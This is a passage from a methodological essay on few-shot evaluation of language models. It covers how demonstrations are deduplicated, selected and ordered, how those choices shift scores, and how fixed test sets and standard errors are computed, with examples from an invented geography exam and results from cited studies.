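|---|---|---|---|
| What is the name of the line at zero degrees longitude? | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Which line marks zero degrees latitude? | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |

The first is the same question in different words, but it scores much lower than the second, which has a different answer. Word overlap can therefore only select candidate pairs, using a low threshold, and a person has to read them. Listing every pair with the same correct answer, such as "Prime Meridian", also helps catch copies that share hardly any words.

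The longitude question can make the latitude question easier even though the two aren't copies. If both offer the Equator, the Prime Meridian, the Tropic of Cancer and the Arctic Circle, a demonstration that identifies the Prime Meridian as the line of zero longitude rules out one option for the latitude question. This raises a guessing model's chance of a correct answer from one in four to one in three, which is reason enough that the evaluator should remove the longitude question from the pool. Questions that share a map or a passage need the same care.

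With invented results for each check, the split might go as follows.

| Step | Sample questions remaining | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Collect both sets | 40 | 600 |
| Remove two exact copies of past questions | 38 | 600 |
| Remove one reworded copy | 37 | 600 |
| Remove one question that gives away part of another answer | 36 | 600 |
| Set aside five demonstrations | 31 | 600 |

All the removals come from the sample test, which has questions to spare. Leaving the past papers intact lets another evaluator with a different demonstration pool use the same 600 questions. The check should come before choosing the demonstrations, so that nobody has to replace one after seeing scores.

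Evaluators can use the 31 remaining questions to try out the few-shot prompt and the answer extraction, as OpenAI did with its nonholdout exam papers.

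## Choosing the demonstrations and how the choice changes scores

Removing duplicates and giveaways left 36 of the 40 questions in the geography sample test, which reduced the number of possible sets of five from 658,008 to 376,992. The evaluator has to pick one of these sets to use with all 600 test questions.

Some differences between sets, such as the balance of correct answers, are visible before any model runs. Suppose each letter is the correct answer to nine of the 36 questions. Only 28% of the possible five-question sets would then include all four letters, and in 35% of them at least three answers would be the same letter. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured the most common answer in its demonstrations, which they called majority-label bias. A prompt with four demonstrations answered A and one answered B could therefore push a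 model towards A whenever it is unsure.

Sets of demonstrations also differ in how closely they resemble the test question. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) got better results by retrieving the most similar solved examples for each question than by choosing examples at random. A fixed design rules this out because every question gets the same demonstrations, whether it is about glaciers or birth rates. A fixed set can at most cover the test's main topics.

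Correct labels turned out to matter less than most people expected. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy often fell only slightly. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format. Answer keys still need care, because later work found that larger models are better at picking up changed labels from the prompt, so they could learn from an error. Explanations can also differ in quality, even when they reach the correct answer.

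### Correct demonstrations that lower scores

Those early findings leave open whether a demonstration with a correct answer can hurt performance. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested this by rewriting demonstrations while keeping each answer correct. In their main experiment, models classified film reviews as positive or negative after seeing 32 solved examples. The rewriting reversed a review's meaning with a small edit and changed the label to match. For example, "I can say" became "I can't say" in front of praise for a film, and the label changed from positive to negative. The test reviews stayed the same. The table shows average accuracy over 100 random runs.

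| Model | No demonstrations | 32 original | 16 of 32 rewritten | All 32 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% or higher up to 24 rewritten | 99.4% |

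With all 32 reviews rewritten, Llama-2-7B scored far lower than with no demonstrations. A control experiment makes it unlikely that the model had simply failed to identify the task. When the researchers replaced all 32 reviews with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, Llama-2-7B scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 95.1%. Correct but unusual reviews therefore lowered scores more than sentences with no opinion in them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the repeated negations made reversal look like part of the task, so the model also reversed its labels for ordinary reviews. They offer this as a way to think about the result, not a full account of what happens inside the model.

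They found smaller losses in logic problems with eight demonstrations, where they added irrelevant facts to the demonstration questions and shuffled the premises but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. On the hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% and Qwen2.5-14B from 74.5% to 67.6%, while Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. In mathematics, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there were. Of the Llama-2 models they tested, only the smallest scored clearly lower on the harder problems.

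To separate correctness from usefulness, the paper defines the utility of demonstration i in a set D as

R(D without i) − R(D),

where R is the error rate on the test questions. A positive value means that the demonstration helps. Whether its answer is correct depends on the demonstration alone, but its utility also depends on the other demonstrations, the model and the test. A question can be useful in one set of five and harmful in another.

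A draw from an official sample test is unlikely to be as lopsided as 32 reversed reviews, but it could easily be mildly lopsided. Exams often contain negatively worded questions, such as "Which of these is not a renewable resource?", and a random set of five might include three of them. This is mainly a concern for small models, and limiting the number of such questions has no downside.

### What five random draws showed

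Ordinary random draws can also give quite different scores. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, asked models whether part of a software design fulfils a requirement, using documents from a NASA instrument. For each of three shot counts, they drew five random demonstration sets with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and ran each set five times with GPT-4o mini. The table gives F2, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall (the share of true links found) and precision (the share of reported links that are true), with more weight on recall.

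| Draw | Two demonstrations | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Without demonstrations the model scored 0.57, so a lucky pair of examples helped and an unlucky pair hurt.

Alturayeif and colleagues describe the variation between draws as "ranging between 0.03 and 0.08", which matches the standard deviations across the five draws for precision, recall and F2 taken together. For F2 alone, the standard deviation was 0.03 to 0.05, and the gap between the best and worst draw was 0.09 to 0.11. Repeated runs with the same demonstrations varied much less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03, so most of the spread came from the demonstrations.

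The test set was small, however. The dataset has 45 true links, so the 40% reserved for testing would contain about 18, and finding one more would raise recall by more than five points. For a 600-question exam, the standard deviation of about two points that Li and colleagues measured is probably a better guide.

The same study compared random selection with three systematic rules. The diversity rule picks demonstrations that differ most from each other in meaning, the similarity rule picks those most similar to the test question, and the uncertainty rule picks those on which the model is least confident of the right answer. With two demonstrations, the diversity rule scored 0.68, against 0.53 for random selection. With four or six, it scored 0.54, slightly below random selection. The similarity and uncertainty rules showed no statistically significant gain.

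The 0.68 is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers picked the best of nine combinations of rule and shot count using the same test questions that produced the final score. Their other three datasets give a fairer test, because they had already settled on two diverse demonstrations. That choice beat the average random pair on all three, by 0.83 to 0.75, 0.82 to 0.81 and 0.69 to 0.57, though on the second, using no demonstrations scored higher, at 0.88. Diversity therefore seems to help, but less than the first result suggests.

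They also report that balancing the labels improved results under every rule, although the comparison they print includes only balanced sets. The claim is plausible for this task because about 96% of the pairs are unlinked. Two pairs drawn at random would both be unlinked about 92% of the time, and the model would then see no "Yes" example.

Only some of these rules suit a fixed design. Choosing demonstrations by similarity requires a new set for every test question, and choosing them by uncertainty would give each model a different set. Choosing them for diversity avoids both problems.

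### Four ways to choose a fixed set

An evaluator who wants one set for every model usually has four options.

| Rule | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First five questions | Anyone can repeat it from the printed paper | Papers often start with easy questions or group them by topic |
| Random draw with a published seed | Nobody's taste affects the result | In the invented exam, 72% of draws miss at least one letter, and an evaluator can try several seeds |
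| Hand-picked balanced set | It can cover every letter and the main topics | Others can copy the set but not the judgement behind it |
| Best scorer on development questions | It gives a high score on those questions | The winner owes its place partly to luck and may suit one model |

Gu and colleagues combined the first and third rules for OLMES. They read each task's training set from the beginning, ten questions at a time. They skipped ambiguous or inappropriate questions, and some others when one answer letter was becoming too common. If a dataset labelled its questions by topic, they looked for a variety of topics. When a batch gave them fewer than seven suitable questions, they read the next ten. Finally, they reordered the questions so that the first five covered the possible answers, and used those five.

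Their set for ARC-Challenge, the grade-school science benchmark, consists of these questions, in this order (reworded here).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which kind of skin surface gives the most heat when George rubs his hands together? | Dry palms |
| Why do magnets usually stick to a fridge door? | The door contains iron |
| What most likely made a fold in layers of sedimentary rock? | Crustal plates converging |
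| How do scientists now explain the loss of many species at the end of the Mesozoic era? | Dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sunlight |
| Which of these traits does a dog not inherit? | The size of its appetite |

The set covers physics, earth science and biology. Only one question requires picking the exception. A reader can check this in a minute, which is an advantage over a set that exists only as a seed and a script. The full sets for all ten tasks can be downloaded with the OLMES code.

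Gu and colleagues tested how much their choice of demonstrations affected scores by replacing three of the five with others that met the same rules. They ran five base models on ARC-Easy (simpler science questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). The table shows the scores with the original and new sets.

| Model | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
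| Pythia-1B | 63.4 → 62.7 | 40.4 → 39.4 | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 84.0 → 83.4 | 57.8 → 55.2 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 80.6 → 80.5 | 62.2 → 61.6 | 79.3 → 80.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 84.3 → 83.9 | 68.8 → 68.8 | 78.5 → 79.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 92.4 → 92.3 | 77.2 → 78.8 | 81.6 → 82.4 |

The average shift was about 0.8 points and the largest was 2.6. The order of the five models stayed the same on every task, but when two models' scores shift in opposite directions, the gap between them changes by the sum of the shifts. On OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B's lead over Llama2-7B grew from 19.4 points to 23.6. A change of 4.2 points is too small to reverse a lead that wide, but it could reverse model X's invented 1.5-point lead over model Y.

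The paper reports that most of the differences are below one point and the largest is 1.4. These figures are smaller than the shifts in the table because they compare the original score with the average of four setups, including the original, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. The shifts in the table are the relevant figures for someone who will use a single set of demonstrations.

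The test was also mild, because two demonstrations stayed in place, the new ones followed the same rules, and each task had only one replacement set. Gu and colleagues expect larger differences from random draws, which can have unbalanced answers or include faulty questions. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The test does suggest that two carefully chosen sets give similar scores, which supports choosing demonstrations carefully.

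### Why the best-scoring set misleads

When an evaluator tries several sets of demonstrations on only 31 spare geography questions and keeps the highest-scoring set, one or two lucky answers can decide the choice.

The chosen demonstrations may also favour one model. If the evaluator picks the set on which model X does best, the demonstrations are fitted to X but not to the models it is compared with. Picking the best set for each model separately removes that advantage, but the models are then no longer tested with the same demonstrations.

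Perez, Kiela and Cho objected to this kind of search for another reason in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). Researchers said that models learned from a handful of examples, but used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. The paper calls this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, researchers may use only the handful of examples, even to choose the prompt. By this standard, the development questions that Brown and colleagues used to tune GPT-3's number of shots are part of the data that GPT-3 needed.

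Perez and colleagues then measured how well a researcher could choose under the stricter rule. They used 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 prompt wordings for each and five solved examples. They chose wordings mainly by cross-validation, testing the model on each example in turn with the other four as demonstrations. Across nine models, the wordings chosen this way scored five to seven points below the best available. For most model sizes, the chosen wording beat the average one only about 56% of the time. In about 27% of cases, selection lowered accuracy by around 13%.

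The researchers used up to 40 examples, the size of the geography sample test, and found no consistent improvement in models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They were choosing between prompt wordings rather than demonstration sets, and the models are old. But the difficulty is statistical, and a newer model doesn't make 40 questions more informative. Their advice to report every prompt considered and how the final one was chosen, and to run the test once, still applies.

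Papers normally compare a model's score on four-option questions with 25%, the expected score of one random guesser. But if researchers try t sets of demonstrations and report the best score, the fair comparison is with the expected best score of t random guessers, as Yauney and Mimno (2024) propose in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*.

Let n be the number of questions and F(k) the probability that one guesser gets at most k of them right. All t guessers get at most k right with probability F(k)^t, provided that they guess independently. The best of them therefore gets exactly k right with probability F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t, and the expected best accuracy is

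(1/n) Σ k · [F(k)^t − F(k−1)^t],

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n and F(−1) is 0. With t = 1 this is the ordinary baseline. For 100 two-option questions and ten guessers it gives 57.5%, not 50%.

Suppose that the geography evaluator tries 20 demonstration sets on the 31 spare questions. A single guesser would get 7.75 right on average, or 25%, while the best of 20 guessers would get about 12.4 right, or 40%. Suppose also that a weak model gets 13 right with its best set. The best of 20 guessers would do at least that well 44% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a single guesser, so the result is much less impressive than it would be if the evaluator had tried only one set.

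Yauney and Mimno applied this to six models with about seven billion parameters, compressed to save memory, on 16 tasks with at most 200 questions each. They usually tried 200 demonstration sets per task and kept the best score. Of 288 best scores, 255 beat the ordinary baseline but only 199 beat the stronger one. So 22% of the scores that beat the ordinary baseline were no better than the best of as many random guessers as there were demonstration sets.

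They also checked which baseline better predicts whether a winning set will beat chance on new questions. The ordinary baseline was right slightly more often (82% against 79%), but mostly because it nearly always predicted success and success was common. The stronger baseline gave fewer false positives, but using it requires knowing t, which papers seldom report. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023, three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of tries.

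The baseline is most useful for scores near chance. A model that gets 70% on the geography questions clearly beats guessing, but the formula can't show whether its lead over another model comes from a favourable set. The simplest protection against this is to choose the set without looking at any scores.

### Choosing five geography questions

For the invented exam, the evaluator can draw demonstrations at random and still get the balance of a hand-picked set. Before running any model, the evaluator publishes the following rule with a date.

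1. A geography teacher solves the 36 questions without the answer key. Any question on which the teacher and the key disagree leaves the pool.
2. Software lists the remaining questions by number and draws five at random. The seed is the date on the sample test, 20260512.
3. The set passes if it includes every letter from A to D, one question from each of the exam's five topics and exactly one question with a table of figures. No more than one question may ask which option is not true.
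4. If the set fails, the software draws again without restarting the random-number generator. The evaluator uses the first set that passes.
5. If someone later finds an error in a demonstration, the evaluator moves to the next set that passes and reruns every model.

Taking the seed from the sample test stops the evaluator from trying several seeds and keeping a favourite. The conditions in step 3 still involve judgement, but anyone can read them and object. They are also strict enough that perhaps one set in 200 would pass, which would still leave nearly 1,900 to choose from.

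Suppose the teacher agrees with the key on all 36 questions and the 143rd draw is the first to pass. That draw contains these questions.

| Topic | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers and landforms | Which of these rivers flows into the Black Sea? | B |
| Weather and climate | Which instrument measures air pressure? | D |
| Maps | How far apart are two villages that are 4 cm apart on a 1:50,000 map? | C |
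| Population | Which country in the table has the fastest natural growth? | A |
| Economy | Which of these jobs belongs to the primary sector? | B |

The evaluator still has to choose the order of the five demonstrations. The software can simply draw more sets of the same kind if they are needed, for instance to see how much the score depends on this set.

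## Ordering the demonstrations and how the order changes scores

The five geography demonstrations can appear in 120 orders. A language model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches a demonstration it can draw on the ones before it but not the ones after it. Moving the river question from first place to last therefore changes what the model computes for all five demonstrations, which can change its answer to the test question.

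### Recency bias

The best-documented effect of order is recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues measured it in a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and half of the test reviews were positive. After two positive demonstrations followed by two negative ones, it heavily favoured "Negative". When only the last of the four demonstrations was negative, it still answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time, so recency bias outweighed majority-label bias, the tendency to give the most common answer in the prompt.

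The same thing happened when the model completed facts, such as a person's place of birth. It repeated the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than that answer was correct. For the second, third and fourth demonstrations, the excess was 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 points.

These biases mostly shifted the model's probabilities toward one answer without reducing its ability to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With one prompt, the model rated too many reviews as more than 50% likely to be positive. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a way to correct the probabilities. They replaced the test review with "N/A", which should get 50% for each answer, but with one prompt the model gave it 61.8% for "Positive". They then divided each answer's probability for a real review by the same answer's probability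 for "N/A" and chose the answer with the larger result. A review rated 60% positive gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so it counts as negative.

The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but it needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. An evaluator would also have to apply it to every model in the comparison.

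### The permutation experiments of 2021

Zhao and colleagues also took ten sets of four film reviews and ran the same GPT-3 model on all 24 orders of each. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. With two demonstrations, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came before the positive one. Reversing them cut the score to 51.3%, about what a model would get by answering "Negative" almost every time.

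Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, extended the experiment to 11 classification tasks and to models from 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. They usually tried 24 orders of each of five demonstration sets, on 256 test items per task. On film reviews, some orders gave more than 85% and others about 50%. The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points against 10.7 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. But when it had to separate subjective from objective sentences, its standard deviation was still 7.3 points. (These figures also include some variation between demonstration sets.)

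An order that suited one model often failed with another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. When Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders by score, the rankings for the two GPT-3 models correlated at only 0.05. Patterns of answers, such as alternating positive and negative, were no more consistent between models. Most of the bad prompts produced lopsided predictions, as recency bias would suggest, but a model's size and the particular texts evidently mattered too, so no simple rule about which answer comes last can guarantee a good order.

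The models in both experiments are now old, and later results show smaller effects. Hugging Face tested the best base models on its leaderboard with up to seven billion parameters on parts of MMLU, using the same five demonstrations in two different orders. It repeated the comparison with eight prompt formats. The largest difference was 3 points, twice the invented lead of model X over model Y.

*Delta-KNN* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations with Llama-3.1-8B on detecting Alzheimer's disease from people's descriptions of a picture. With randomly chosen demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 68.8% to 81.2% on one test set and from 66.9% to 75.4% on another. The second set has only 130 people, so its 8.5-point range is about 11 diagnoses.

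Some of the variation that researchers attribute to order may come from the choice of demonstrations. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, tried to separate the two on seven classification tasks. They fixed the demonstrations and every other random choice, tried ten orders, and repeated this for 20 combinations of the other choices. They then calculated an importance score,

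(s_order − s_other) / s_total,

where s_order is the average standard deviation across orders, s_other is the standard deviation that the other choices produce, and s_total is the standard deviation when everything varies. They call a factor important if its score is above zero. Order did not consistently reach that level, though it mattered more on tasks with more possible answers.

This threshold is demanding. If reordering produces a standard deviation of two points and all the other choices together produce three, order counts as unimportant, even though two points are enough to reverse a close comparison. I read the result as a good reason not to attribute all the variation in scores to order, but I don't think it justifies ignoring order.

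### Ten sets in ten orders

Li and colleagues compared the effects of demonstration order and selection directly in *Order Matters*, the source of the two-point estimates used so far. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each task, they built ten demonstration sets, put each set in ten orders, and scored all 100 prompts on the same 500 test questions.

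To compare different sets of demonstrations "in the same order", the researchers first sorted each set by a fixed rule. They sorted classification sets by answer and then alphabetically, and sets with free-form answers alphabetically. An order is then a permutation, such as "third, first, fourth, second", that can be applied to any sorted set.

Let a(i, j) be the accuracy with set i in order j, and let SD stand for standard deviation. Order sensitivity is

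(1/10) Σᵢ SD(a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10)),

and selection sensitivity is

(1/10) Σⱼ SD(a(1, j), …, a(10, j)).

A smaller grid with invented scores shows the calculation.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | SD across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 70% | 72% | 74% | 2 |
| Set 2 | 69% | 70% | 71% | 1 |
| Set 3 | 71% | 74% | 77% | 3 |
| SD across sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | |

The last column averages 2 points, which is the order sensitivity. The bottom row also averages 2 points, which is the selection sensitivity.

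In the real experiment, the averages over all models and tasks were 1.97 points for order and 2.25 for selection. Both averages include the effects of particular combinations of set and order, so adding them would count those effects twice. The next table gives the results for nine of the 15 models, in percentage points.

| Model | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
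| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek distill 1.5B | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek distill 7B | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Larger models' scores tended to vary less, but with clear exceptions. The paper describes GPT-5 nano as apparently the most sensitive to order, although the sensitivity figures it reports are higher for Llama 3 8B and both DeepSeek models. Order affected GPT-5 nano more than selection did, by the widest margin of any model.

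The results also varied by task. The last column gives the lowest and highest order sensitivity of any single model.

| Dataset | Task | Order | Selection | Range for order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topics | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.7–5.9 |
| DBPedia | Encyclopedia topics | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.5–8.8 |
| NYT Locations | Places in news articles | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.6–4.3 |
| NYT Topics | News topics | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.8–4.5 |
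| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.7–5.3 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.0–2.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.6–4.4 |

MMLU is the closest match to the geography exam. The paper's model-by-model figures for order sensitivity on MMLU average about 1.4 points, slightly below the 1.7 in its summary. Gemma-3 27B raises that average considerably, with a sensitivity of 5.3 points. The other 14 models ranged from 0.7 to 1.9, and about one point was typical. Reordering the demonstrations in a four-option exam will therefore probably shift a model's score by about a point, but the shift could be much larger for a particular model.

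The choice of demonstrations mattered 46% more than their order on the mathematics tasks but only 9% more on the others. The sorting method may partly explain this. If every classification set has the same number of examples for each answer, a given order puts the same answers in the same positions in every set. Recency bias then makes scores more sensitive to order but hardly affects their sensitivity to selection. An ordinary random draw changes both the questions and the positions of the answers, so choosing a new set in practice could matter more than these figures suggest.

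The study's main limitation is its choice of models. Because of cost, Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5, any Claude model or any other flagship model. They also used only English-language tasks, and their prompts had between 8 and 28 demonstrations, more than the five in the geography exam.

### Stronger models and longer prompts

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested the effect of demonstration order on two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Reordering the demonstrations changed the result for at most 0.5% of 200 GSM8K problems, but for 32% to 54% of 156 HumanEval programming problems.

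Grade-school mathematics is easy for these models and each problem has one correct answer, whereas many different programs can solve the same programming problem. Paruchuri and colleagues suggest that the order influences which of several equivalent programs a model writes. Many of the changes in output may therefore not affect correctness.

They also don't report how often the programs changed when the order stayed the same. This check matters even when the software always picks the most probable token. In another of their experiments, which reordered the evidence given with medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 20% of questions across six orders, but also on 11% when it received the identical prompt six times. More than half of the apparent order effect could therefore have been variation that occurs even when the prompt is unchanged.

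*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order in longer prompts, with up to 128 demonstrations. The demonstrations included chains of thought, which are worked solutions that show each step. The researchers put each demonstration set in five random orders. As they added demonstrations, the standard deviation of scores across orders stayed low on classification tasks but grew on reasoning tasks. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model learns a method from the sequence of solutions, so an abrupt change of subject can disrupt that learning.

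They repeated the reasoning tests with newly sampled demonstrations and found a less regular pattern. The table gives the standard deviation across five orders, in percentage points. The final column uses 128 demonstrations for number theory and 90 for geometry.

| Model and subject | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
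| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise, and five orders give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the figure in the table. The results show that adding worked solutions does not eliminate order sensitivity, but they are weaker evidence that it always makes the problem worse.

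In the same study, the researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-5.2 with one set of 16 geometry demonstrations in two orders, so that the content changed either gradually or abruptly from one demonstration to the next. The model scored 80.4% with the gradual order and 72.7% with the abrupt one. With 128 demonstrations, the gap was only 0.6 points, which fits poorly with the idea that sensitivity to order grows with length. The researchers deliberately chose contrasting orders, so scores from two random orders would probably differ less. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that order doesn't affect a strong model's scores.

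### Rules for choosing an order

An evaluator can keep the demonstrations in their source order, sort them, shuffle them with a published seed, or search for a high-scoring order. The first three methods can produce different orders. For example, suppose the geography demonstrations appear in the sample test in the order maps, rivers, weather, population, economy.

| Rule | Answers in the prompt | Main weakness |
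|---|---|---|
| Source order | C B D A B | The paper's grouping by topic or difficulty carries over into the prompt |
| Alphabetical by question | C A D B B | Similar wording, and sometimes the same answer, can end up together |
| Shuffle with a published seed | Any of the 120 orders | One order in ten ends with both B answers |
| Search on development questions | Whichever order scores best | It needs many questions and may suit only one model |

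Alphabetical order puts the two B answers last here, so recency bias favours B, as majority-label bias already does. Sorting by answer letter would be worse for a larger set, because all the D answers would come last. Li and colleagues sorted their sets this way only as a starting point for reordering.

Their search method finds good orders when there is enough data. They tried up to 128 orders on 1,000 development questions and ran the best one on the test set. For classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach 98% of the best possible accuracy, while tasks with free-form answers needed 64 to 100 orders to reach 95%. About 250 development questions gave nearly the same results as 1,000, but the geography evaluator can set aside only 31.

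The winning orders did not carry over between the two mathematics datasets. The table shows average accuracy for nine models.

| Test | Average order | Its own best order | Best order from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.0% | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| MATH | 14.8% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

This is not very surprising, because an order such as "third, first, fourth, second" applies to different problems when the dataset changes. But it means an evaluator can't reuse a good order from another benchmark.

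Lu and colleagues devised a way to search for a good order without labelled questions. The model writes sample inputs, and the method selects orders for which the model's predicted answers are spread most evenly. This improved accuracy by 13% on average, relative to the average order. But the method chooses a separate order for each model, so it cannot be used in a design that fixes one order for all models.

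For the geography exam, I would set a condition before any scoring that the two B answers must be apart and neither can be last, then use a seeded shuffle until the order of the five demonstrations meets it. Of the 120 possible orders, 36 meet this condition. Suppose the first is rivers, weather, economy, population, maps, which gives the answers B, D, B, A, C. A model may now lean slightly towards C because it comes last. The condition only prevents the two biases from favouring the same letter, and it can't replace checking how scores vary over several orders.

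The evaluator should then publish the five questions in this order. A list of question numbers with no stated order would leave 120 possible prompts. Researchers still often don't examine the effect of order. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a November study of few-shot prompting, says it did not test reordering. Printing the complete prompt takes a page at most and lets others test the effect of reordering it.

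## Fixing the test set and computing its sampling error

The 600 test questions need to be fixed, just as the five demonstrations are. A fixed test set is a published list of named questions (such as "June 2019, paper 1, question 14") with an answer key and a version number. If someone finds an error in the key, the evaluator corrects it, changes the version number and re-marks every model's saved replies. Each published score should include the version number, because scores from different versions are not comparable.

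Sometimes the corrections are extensive. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) listed 135 corrected and 12 removed problems across all four tiers. The first version remains available, so readers can still check older scores.

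An evaluator who runs only part of a large benchmark has to fix that part too. For most datasets with more than 1,500 questions, Gu and colleagues run 1,000, drawn with Python's random-number generator and the seed 1234. They cut HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a text, from 10,042 questions to 1,000, but they run all 14,042 MMLU test questions. A seed selects the same questions only if the full list starts in the same order, so publishing the question numbers as well is safer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) also publishes hashes, short codes computed from the text of its prompts, which anyone can recompute to confirm that a copy is unchanged.

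### Why a fixed set is still a sample

Rerunning a model on the same 600 questions with the same prompts and settings should give the same score, but it can't show how the model would have done on 600 other questions from the same syllabus. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this uncertainty "data noise". It can be ignored only when no other questions matter, as in a driving theory test whose published questions candidates are supposed to memorise.

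The size of the uncertainty follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a model would answer a share p of all possible questions correctly. Its mark on one randomly drawn question is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of the mark, which is its average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent questions add up, so the total of n marks has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the score divides the variance by n². The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over repeated draws of n questions, is therefore

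√(p(1 − p)/n).

The value of p is unknown, so the evaluator uses the observed score. For a score of 70% on 600 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/600) = 0.019, or 1.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 66.3% to 73.7%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are random draws from an unlimited supply, as Miller (2024) makes explicit in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Questions from past exam papers fit this assumption only roughly. If the examining body changes the syllabus, for instance, the interval doesn't cover the resulting change in scores.

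Gu and colleagues justify their 1,000-question limit by noting that prompt format and similar choices usually affect scores more than the extra questions would. At a score of 80%, the limit raises HellaSwag's standard error from 0.4 points to 1.3. The larger error is still small compared with a change of several points from a new prompt format, but it could hide a one-point difference between two models tested with the same prompt.

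Many published error bars have no clear label, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, which also reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. In the geography exam, the same result could be written as "70 ± 1.9" with a standard error or "70 ± 3.7" with a 95% interval.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose that models A and B both take the geography exam, with these invented results.

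| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 378 | 60 |
| A wrong | 36 | 126 |

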